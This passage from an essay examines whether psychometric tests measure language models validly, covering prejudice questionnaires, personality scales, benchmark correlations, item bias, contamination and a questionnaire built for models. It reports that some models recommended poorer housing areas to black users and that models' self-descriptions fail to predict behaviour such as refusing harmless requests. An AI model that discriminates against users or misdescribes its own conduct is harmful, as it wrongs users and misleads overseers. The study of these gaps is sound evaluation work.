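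Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (rank correlation 0.53). Respect for authority correlated with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need protection, at 0.43, and concern for fairness correlated with hostile sexism at −0.28. With 17 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be statistically significant, so only the correlation between sexism and racism is significant.

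Agreement with behaviour was much worse. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, could not follow the task instructions, which left 16 models. Among these, the correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were at best weakly positive for one subject and negative for the other two, sexism and racism. On those two, the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave worst.

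### How good the criteria were

A good questionnaire can look useless if the task it is meant to predict measures behaviour poorly, so the tasks need as much scrutiny as the questionnaires. The housing task gives the clearest results. It uses an index that adds up seven standardised indicators for an area, including income, rent and poverty. The score is the difference on this index between the areas the model recommends to white users and those it recommends to black users, so zero means equal treatment.

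| Gemma 3 | Score | Qwen 2.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.01 | 7B | 0.86 |
| 4B | 1.43 | 14B | 1.83 |
| 12B | 2.56 | 32B | 2.66 |
| 27B | 2.37 | 72B | 3.21 |

Larger models mostly treated black users worse, although Jung and colleagues report that larger models in a family tended to score lower on the racism scale. One possible reason is that a model can steer people to richer or poorer areas only if it has learned which areas are which, and Gemma 3 1B may have learned too little about Chicago to discriminate. Larger models have probably also learned more about which questionnaire answers people approve of. The task score therefore reflects knowledge as well as prejudice. But a landlord's website that used one of these models would still give black users worse recommendations, and its owner could not have predicted this from a low score on the racism scale.

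The reference letters are a weaker criterion. The researchers counted words in five categories and compared the odds of each category in letters for men and for women. A score of 1 means no difference, and the models scored between 1.42 and 1.75. But the published list of "communal" words, those stereotypically associated with women, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman uses "her" where a letter about a man uses "his", so it will contain more communal words even if the letters are otherwise identical.

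Suppose that two letters of 400 words each contain ten other communal words, three uses of "her" or "him" as an object, and twelve of "her" or "his" as a possessive. The woman's letter then has 25 communal words and the man's has 13, which gives an odds ratio of

(25/375) / (13/387) ≈ 1.98

If the other four categories show no difference, the average is (1.98 + 4)/5, or about 1.20, so a perfectly even-handed model would look sexist. Some of the differences between models may come from how often they use pronouns, though this doesn't explain why the correlation with the questionnaire was negative. The order of the models is also uncertain, because their scores were close together and a single model's score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.14.

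The questionnaires' failure to predict housing recommendations is therefore better evidence against them than their failure to predict the letters. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. People may also hide their opinions on a questionnaire, but the psychologists who designed these questionnaires checked them against other evidence about people, and that check has mostly failed for models.

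### Personality scores and the text a model writes

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result from tests of 18 models. The researchers gave each model two Big Five questionnaires and eleven tests of related attributes, such as aggression and creativity. They repeated every test under 1,250 combinations of instructions and short self-descriptions, for example "I like to remodel homes".

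In the best models, the two personality questionnaires agreed closely. The average correlation between matching traits was 0.90 for GPT-4o, but 0.00 for Llama 2 70B, which was not trained to follow instructions. Scores also correlated with related tests much as they do in people. In the largest Flan-PaLM model, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement. The researchers count this as criterion validity, but the criterion is another questionnaire. Jung and colleagues' study shows that models' questionnaire scores can agree with each other without predicting behaviour.

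In a further experiment, the researchers used 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely", to ask models for a trait at one of nine levels. In eleven of twelve models, the requested level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. When four of the models wrote social media posts under similar instructions, the posts also showed the requested personality. The 2025 journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits the claim of validity to some models under specific prompts. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts behaviour in the real world.

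The questionnaire and the posts have a common cause, however, which is the instruction. Let z be the level of extraversion that the instruction asks for, Q the questionnaire score and T the extraversion of the posts:

Q = az + u

T = bz + v

If u and v are unrelated to z and to each other, then

Cov(Q, T) = ab × Var(z)

Across instructions that range from "extremely silent" to "extremely talkative", z varies a lot, so the covariance between Q and T is large. If Q and T each correlate at 0.9 with z and have nothing else in common, they correlate at 0.81 with each other. Without such instructions, z doesn't vary and the covariance is zero.

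This makes the questionnaire useful to a company checking whether its chatbot has adopted a cheerful persona. But it doesn't show that a model's score without a persona predicts how it will treat users. Testing that would require comparing scores and posts among models that all received the same instruction, which is closer to what Jung and colleagues did. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one varied the instruction and the other varied the model.

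### Benchmarks that rise and fall together

Ability tests have a better record, at least at predicting one another. Kearns (2026) summarises the earlier work in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. In a 2023 study of 29 models, the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. In the study of 591 models that found a general factor, it was 0.73, and that factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used scores on seven benchmarks to predict performance on more complex tasks. Their formula, fitted to weaker results, predicted stronger ones more accurately than formulas based on model size or training compute (the amount of calculation used in training).

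Psychologists check that tests of different abilities correlate less than tests of the same ability, a property called discriminant validity. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate as strongly with a geography quiz as with each other, their correlation is not evidence that they measure mathematical ability in particular.

Part of any such correlation may simply reflect model size. Suppose that size explains 32 per cent of the variance in each of two scores. Size alone then gives them a correlation of √0.32 × √0.32, or 0.32. If the actual correlation is 0.64, the correlation that remains among models of equal size is

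(0.64 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.47

Kearns compared how 4,395 downloadable models ranked on 19 multiple-choice tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93, but a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11, so the tasks were not all measuring the same thing.

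To remove the effect of size, Kearns borrowed the curve from item response theory and put the logarithm of the number of parameters, log n, in the place of ability:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−d(log n − b)))

Here c is the score from blind guessing, and b and d are the difficulty and discrimination of a whole task. Size explained between 12 and 52 per cent of the variance, depending on the task. Kearns then subtracted each model's expected score from its actual score and correlated the differences. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

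Most of the correlation therefore remains, so parameter count can't fully explain it. Training compute could explain some of the rest, because it also depends on the amount of training text, which can differ greatly between two models with 7 billion parameters. Skill at following the multiple-choice format could also raise all 19 scores. So could a broad ability to solve problems, which these data can't separate from the other explanations.

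### An attempt to separate size from ability

Kearns also built a "structured capabilities model", a factor analysis in which a language model's size influences several latent abilities, which in turn influence its scores. An ordinary factor analysis of the same data found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance explained by all the factors. In the new analysis, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was only a stand-in for size.

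The published comparisons don't support that explanation. The new analysis made two changes: it added size, and it rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped curve. When Kearns rescaled the scores without adding size, the dominant factor still broke up, and the three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Those three factors also still rose with size, which explained between 38 and 55 per cent of the variance in each.

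A more practical test is whether models' scores on some tasks predict their scores on another. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18 tasks, and fitted a formula to the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the omitted task. Kearns then used the formula to predict the top 20 per cent.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
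| Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.473 |
| Kearns's structured model | 1.156 |

The difference between the last two methods isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of it comes from a single task. But both methods that used the other scores beat size alone on all 19 tasks. A model's benchmark scores therefore help predict how it will do on another benchmark, even when its parameter count is already known.

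That gives some support to Hardt's recommendation to use scores to choose between models. But the evidence only compares one set of multiple-choice puzzles with another from the same collection. Kearns describes the tasks as contrived and unlike real-world situations, so they can't show whether scores would predict which model writes the better contract.

### From an exam mark to the job

Professional exams are supposed to indicate how well someone will do work that the exams don't test. Passing the bar exam, for example, reassures a new lawyer's clients that she can interview a witness or notice when a client has left something out. But the exam is only part of the evidence. Most American states also require a law degree, and doctors have to work under supervision before they can practise alone. Exam results are informative partly because the same years of training usually produce both the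 knowledge tested and the other skills the job requires.

According to Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, a word like "reasoning" gets much of its meaning from the other abilities that go with it in people, so people who hear that a model can reason are likely to expect those abilities too. Freiesleben recommends that researchers write down how they expect abilities to be related before they build a benchmark. Theories of human ability are a reasonable start, but the relations may differ in models. One advantage of studying models is that the same model can take hundreds of tests, which few people would agree to do.

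An exam could rank models perfectly and still be misleading about the quality of their work. In this invented example, people and models take the same exam, and experienced lawyers then rate their work on real cases out of 100:

| Exam mark | Rating of people's work | Rating of models' work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 25 |
| 70 | 65 | 35 |
| 80 | 75 | 45 |
| 90 | 85 | 55 |

Within each group, the exam predicts the ratings exactly. A firm that wants the best of the four models should pick the one with 90. But that model's work is only as good as that of a person with 60, and a firm that expected the work of a person with 90 would be 30 points too optimistic. If W is the rating, X the exam mark, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a model, then

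W = X − 5 − 30G

Psychologists call this differential prediction. It resembles differential item functioning (DIF), except that the groups differ on the criterion instead of on an item. The gap could also favour models, for example if the job were mostly searching long documents. A high correlation among models doesn't show the gap's size or direction, because replacing 30 with any other number would leave the correlation unchanged.

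One reason exam scores may not predict performance on longer work is that exams mark each question separately. A score of 95 out of 100 is excellent, but if a task has ten steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Lawyers who check their work catch many of their mistakes, and models may too, but an exam made up of separate questions doesn't measure how well either does this.

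A model's high mark on new bar exam questions is good evidence that it will do well on another exam of the same kind, and some evidence about which of two models to try first. It does not establish that the model can do a lawyer's job, though the model may well be able to. In medicine, Kearns warns that patients could be harmed if hospitals and clinics introduce AI systems too early because the systems' abilities were misjudged. To find out whether a model can do legal work, a law firm could give it a sample of past cases, mix its work with that of the firm's own lawyers, and have a partner rate all of it without knowing who did what.

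## How far the tests can be repaired

A blind comparison of legal work would answer the firm's question, but it is slow, and the firm would have to repeat it for each new model. Repairing the exam would take less work. Psychometricians have long repaired tests that work differently for two groups of people, and some of their methods can also be used to compare people with models. But these methods can't detect an advantage that makes every question easier for models by the same amount, because detecting it requires information beyond the answers.

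### Repairs to single questions

One way to repair an item with DIF is to rewrite it. In the lawnmower problem, the shop could "put back half of what it took off" instead of "rescinding half the markdown". The arithmetic stays the same, but a pupil needs less English to understand the problem. Dropping the item is easier but can narrow the test. A chemistry test without diagrams might work more similarly for students and chatbots, but it would cover less chemistry.

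Wallin and Huang describe a compromise called partial invariance, which keeps an item that works differently for students and chatbots but gives it a separate difficulty in each group. The item still helps to rank test-takers within each group, while the comparison between groups uses only anchor items, which work alike in both. If a chatbot and a student have the same chance of success on the anchors, the analyst takes them to be equally able and can then measure how much harder a diagram is for the chatbot. A looser version, approximate invariance, lets every item differ between the groups, assuming that the differences are small and centre on zero.

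An analyst who cares only about total scores can sometimes leave DIF uncorrected, because questions that favour opposite groups may cancel out. But small differences in the same direction add up. If models are 5 percentage points more likely than people of equal ability to answer each of 20 questions correctly, they gain one mark on average.

Balanced wording is a way to correct for response bias. Reverse-keyed items already help separate a trait from a habit of choosing one end of the scale, and the same method works for other features of a question's format. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes GPT models whose moral preferences often reversed when researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". An experimenter can present each dilemma with both sets of labels and in both orders, then average the answers.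 Suppose a model chooses to save more lives 80 per cent of the time when that option comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second. The average is 60 per cent, and the order shifts the rate 20 points above or below it.

Averaging a model's answers over both arrangements of the options removes the bias only if the bias is equally strong in each, and it multiplies the number of questions. It also can't recover a preference that the bias has hidden completely, because a model that always picks the first option averages 50 per cent on every dilemma.

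### An advantage on every question

In item response theory, the log odds of a right answer to item i are

ln(P/(1 − P)) = d(ξ − bᵢ)

where ξ is ability, bᵢ is the item difficulty and d is the item discrimination, here the same for all items. Suppose that every item is harder for models than for people by the same amount c. For a model, the right-hand side becomes

d(ξ − (bᵢ + c)) = d((ξ − c) − bᵢ)

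If every item is harder by c for a model than for people, the model has the same chance of success on each item as it would if its ability were lower by c and the items were exactly as hard as they are for people. No amount of data can therefore show which description is true. A shortcut that makes every item easier is the same case with a negative c.

Three invented questions show the problem. They have a discrimination of 1, and their difficulties for people are −1, 0 and 1.

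| Question | Person, ability 0 | Model, ability 0, shortcut worth 1 on every question | Model, ability 1, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 27% | 50% | 50% |

The two models are indistinguishable. A DIF analysis would flag none of the questions and would estimate both models' ability at one unit above the person's.

Now suppose that the shortcut is partial memory of published answers, and that it helps only on questions 1 and 2. A model of ability 0 then succeeds 88, 73 and 27 per cent of the time. The pattern no longer fits the human difficulties, so the analysis does detect DIF. What it attributes the DIF to depends on the anchor:

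| Anchor | Estimated ability of the model | Apparent DIF |
|---|---|---|
| Question 3 | 0 | Questions 1 and 2 are easier for models by 1 |
| Questions 1 and 2 | 1 | Question 3 is harder for models by 1 |

Both rows fit the answers perfectly. An examiner has a good reason to use question 3 if they know that questions 1 and 2 have been on the web for years and that a colleague wrote question 3 after the model's training ended. They could not have learned this from the answers alone.

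*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) states the limit formally. In its model, with three or more items and large groups, the data determine everything except this shift, and one genuine anchor is enough to determine the shift. If item discrimination can also differ between the groups, the data don't determine the scale's units either, and the analyst needs further assumptions.

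Anchoring on an item that works differently between groups makes sound items look faulty. In Wallin and Huang's five-item example, three items work alike in both groups, and the fourth and fifth are easier for the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst anchors on the fifth, the focal group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8, and the three sound items look 0.8 harder for that group.

Analysts who don't know which items are sound usually assume that most of them are. One method chooses the shift that minimises the sum of the absolute DIF effects. When all items have the same discrimination, this sets the median effect to zero. The method gives the right result for Wallin and Huang's five items because three of the five effects are zero. It gives the wrong result for the partly memorised test because two of the three questions have the same advantage, so it treats those two as sound.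 Other methods start with provisional anchors, remove suspicious items and repeat until the set stops changing, but the final set can still contain unsound items.

Wallin and Huang list DIF that is widespread or mostly in one direction as an unsolved problem for methods without known anchors. Comparisons of people and models are likely to have this problem, because contamination or practice with an exam's format could help a model on most of the questions. In the comparison by Zeinfeld and colleagues, one method flagged most of the chemistry questions. An analyst can at least repeat the comparison with several plausible sets of anchors and report how much the result changes, as Wallin and Huang recommend.

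Most shortcuts, such as eliminating implausible options, help more on some questions than on others. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can detect this unevenness, but the part of the advantage common to all the questions still raises the estimate of ability.

### Taking the shortcut away

People who study animals have faced this problem for more than a century. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes Clever Hans, a German horse who answered questions about arithmetic, clocks and music by tapping a hoof. A commission concluded in 1904 that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping.

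The questioners' faces helped Hans with arithmetic and music alike, so a DIF analysis comparing him with schoolchildren might have found very little. Pfungst found the shortcut by removing it, and the same approach works for the three invented questions. If the experimenter blocks the shortcut and the model's success rates fall from 88, 73 and 50 per cent to 73, 50 and 27, the estimate of its ability falls from 1 to 0. That drop is the amount by which the shortcut had raised the estimate, and no analysis of the original answers could have revealed it. Blocking the shortcut must not make the questions harder in some other way, and testing people under both conditions helps to check this.

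A control condition helps show whether right answers come from the ability a test is meant to measure. Altered alphabets did this for analogy problems. Lin describes another case, from a study by Strachan and colleagues (2024). Llama 2 70B did better than people and GPT-4 at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact, because it nearly always answered that the speaker did not know. When the researchers added stories that implied the speaker did know, the model failed to adjust. That habit had given the right answer on every original story, so comparing those stories with one another would not have exposed it.

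Experimenters also need controls when a model fails. Lin recounts a dispute over puzzles, in which researchers had taken models' failures as evidence of basic limits on their reasoning. A critic replied that some models had run out of room to write their answers and that some puzzles had no solution. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues recommend a separate baseline for skills that a test requires but isn't meant to measure. If a reasoning test requires answers in a particular data format, for example, the experimenter can first ask for something trivial in that format.

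However, each control rules out only an explanation that someone thought of. Mitchell illustrates this with a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the babies then reached for the helper. Controls for a general preference for upward movement did not change the conclusion. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, the babies preferred the character that pushed. The original team objected in 2015 that the new scenes had obscured what the climber was trying to do. A replication in 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

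That took 17 years, and language models, unlike babies, change every few months. A control that becomes public can also end up in the next model's training data. But experiments on models are much faster to run, and the experimenter can give the same model both versions of a question without it remembering the first.

### Questions that look for models' own mistakes

A keystone set works for people because teachers know how pupils misunderstand a concept. Examiners could repair the inference from correct answers to understanding for models by adding questions that expose the mistakes models make. Researchers would have to study those mistakes first, which is why Mitchell wants them to analyse the 12 per cent of answers a model got wrong as carefully as the 88 per cent it got right.

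*Embers of autoregression*, a study Mitchell cites, found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. Examiners can therefore include questions whose right answers are unlikely text. Bean and colleagues suggest varying things that barely affect people but may affect models, such as the number of digits in a sum or irrelevant details in the prompt.

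Targeted questions can make a test much shorter. Suppose a model misapplies a concept in one situation that makes up 5 per cent of the concept's uses. An examiner who draws questions at random needs 59 of them for a 95 per cent chance of including that situation at least once (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). If the examiner knew which situation to test, one question would be enough.

Researchers also need to know which abilities the test should cover, and a theory of human abilities can suggest some. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben uses as an example, reasoning includes extending sequences, drawing logical conclusions and planning several steps ahead. It also correlates with other abilities, such as working memory. A benchmark containing only number sequences would leave out most of these abilities.

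Passing a test that covers more possible mistakes is stronger evidence that a model understands, but nobody can show that the list of mistakes is complete. The list also goes out of date, because questions that GPT-4 got wrong may be easy for its successors, which may have other weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

### Scoring models on a human scale

Another proposal keeps the human test and improves the scoring. Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, used 88 published mathematics questions from the 2011 round of TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science. Random samples of about 4,000 eighth-grade pupils in each of 56 countries and regions had taken the test, and the organisers had published the difficulty and discrimination of each question. Fang and colleagues used those values to place GPT-4 and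 Gemini Pro on the pupils' scale, after giving the questions to image-reading versions of both models with eleven slightly different sets of instructions.

GPT-4 scored above the average pupil in every country. Its lead over South Korea was statistically significant on percentages of correct answers, but the two confidence intervals overlapped on the item response scale. The scoring method also changed the order of the countries. Hungary ranked 11th on percentages and 16th on the item response scale, in a ranking of the two models and the 15 countries and regions in the main comparison. In a later version of the study, Fang and colleagues added two Qwen models, one of which scored below all 15 countries and regions.

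This approach repairs two weaknesses. Many benchmarks compare models with a few crowd workers or with the people who wrote the questions, whereas TIMSS has representative samples of pupils. The item response scale also shows more realistically how uncertain a score is. But it depends on the item curves being the same for models as for pupils, which is in doubt.

The assumption affects the scores because the scale gives more weight to questions that separate strong pupils from weak ones. For example, two open-ended questions might both have a difficulty of 0, but one a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. A test-taker who gets only the first question right has a most likely ability of 0.86, while one who gets only the second right has −0.86, although each answered one question correctly. The extra weight is a mistake if the first question doesn't separate strong models from weak ones, and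 the Cambridge reading questions showed that a question that separates students well may not separate models well.

Fang and colleagues call their comparison valid but concede that using tests validated only on people is debatable, since proficiency may mean something different in a model. They argue that such tests are still better than benchmarks nobody has validated. This argument is reasonable if the alternative is a poorly written test, but the study includes no outside check on whether the models' new scores predict anything better than percentages do.

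The method also needs published questions, along with either the human answers or the item parameters. Fang and colleagues found that, among academic tests, only some years of TIMSS and of PIRLS, a related reading study, met these conditions. Publication makes contamination more likely. To check for this, Fang and colleagues asked the models about the questions' identification codes. None of the models recognised the codes, but a model could remember a question without its code.

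### Questionnaires written for models

Researchers can build an instrument for models instead of borrowing a human scale. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, published in June 2026 by the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras, presents a questionnaire with 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras gave every item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers. He derived the factor loadings from the models' answers and did not assume the Big Five or any other human structure.

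The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors did excellently on the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor, and the loadings from the two halves of the runs matched closely (Tucker's φ of at least 0.957). But the factors fitted badly in a strict confirmatory analysis, with a CFI of 0.528.

To test whether the scores predicted behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests, then had 151 people rate a sample of 300 and three language models rate all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

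| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Noisy ratings can't explain most of this gap. Unreliable measurement lowers any correlation, but Contreras estimated that the human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of up to 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. Raters agreed best about guardedness, which the questionnaire did not predict at all. Claude Opus 4.6's answers made it look far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, although its confidence interval included zero.

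This result suggests that models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to their behaviour. It also makes it less likely that the earlier human questionnaires failed only because they measured human traits that don't suit models. The format may also matter, since scenario items, in which the model chose what it would do, ranked the models in an order unrelated to the ranking from direct statements on the same subjects. The individual correlations are uncertain too, because there were only 25 models and many of them were related.

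Other methods of measuring models have done better. Lin reports that Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how positively or negatively models respond to 5,000 neutral words, and that the scores correlated above 0.85 with the tone of text the models wrote. This is a modest form of prediction because tone is close to what the test measures, but the test doesn't depend on a model's description of itself.

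Developing a test using data from models repairs the calibration, because the loadings come from the population that will take the test. Researchers still have to check whether the scores predict behaviour. Ability tests have an advantage here because solving a problem is an instance of the behaviour being tested, whereas agreeing that "I tend to give concise answers" is not an instance of being concise. The main difficulty is getting enough data. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

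### Matching the evidence to the claim

None of these repairs is necessary for every use of a test, and Lin proposes requiring more evidence for stronger claims. Lin's framework combines psychometrics, which studies what a score means, with causal inference, which studies whether an experiment shows that one thing caused another. Both matter when an experimenter changes a prompt and treats the model's answer as a measure of, say, anxiety. If the measure is unreliable or the two prompts differ in some other way, the experiment provides no evidence about anxiety.

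| Claim | Invented example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a useful tool | It sorts patients' letters by topic | Accuracy on letters that people have sorted, whatever the wording of the prompt |
| The model has some attribute | It is cautious | Reliable scores, evidence of what they mean, and controls for the test conditions |
| The model imitates people | It answers surveys as Canadians do | All of the above, and a match with real Canadians that survives changes of format |
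| The model helps explain the mind | It forgets for the same reasons people do | All of the above, and evidence that its internal processes are informative about people's |

The claim that a model understands a text belongs in the second row. It requires more than a high score, though the model need not work like a human mind. Lin also warns against counting 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants.

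Bean and colleagues led a review of more than 400 benchmarks, about half of which gave no clear definition of what they were meant to measure. Their eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks are to define the ability being tested, keep other skills out of the score, choose representative tasks, admit the limits of reused questions, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and explain why the test supports the intended conclusion.

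Following these standards takes little work compared with running a new experiment. It also tells readers what assumptions a score depends on, which they often don't know and can't learn from statistics. Given a definition of "reading comprehension", a lawyer can at least see whether the test included exceptions to a contract clause. But a benchmark can follow all eight recommendations and still support a false conclusion, and Bean and colleagues don't show that benchmarks which follow them better predict performance on real work.

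### Keeping some comparisons with people

People want to know whether a model reads as well as a lawyer or explains chemistry as well as a teacher, and new tests calibrated only on models can't measure this. Freiesleben starts from human theories partly because a definition of "reasoning" that is too different from the human one will mislead readers, even if it describes models accurately.

Researchers can still give new questions to both people and models, though, as several of the analogy studies did. This costs more than testing models alone, and old scores don't carry over automatically. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, points out that even comparisons among models break down over time when a benchmark replaces its questions, unless someone links the old and new scales. Linking them usually requires keeping some questions in both versions, and these have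 to stay out of training data.

Some comparisons don't need a common scale. Wallin and Huang describe a method that compares pairs of questions. In the invented test where the shortcut helped only on questions 1 and 2, the difference in difficulty between questions 1 and 3 is 2 for people and 3 for models. The difference for models is the same whether their ability is taken to be 0 or 1, because changing the ability estimate moves both difficulties by the same amount. Question 3 is therefore harder for models, relative to question 1, than for people, but the method can't show which of the two questions is responsible.

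For many decisions, success rates alone are enough. A hospital that wants to know whether a model or a clerk is better at sorting patients' letters can give both the same sample of new letters and count the mistakes. As long as the sample resembles the letters the hospital will receive, this comparison needs no latent variable or anchor items. The result would not show that the model understands medicine, or even that it could answer the letters.
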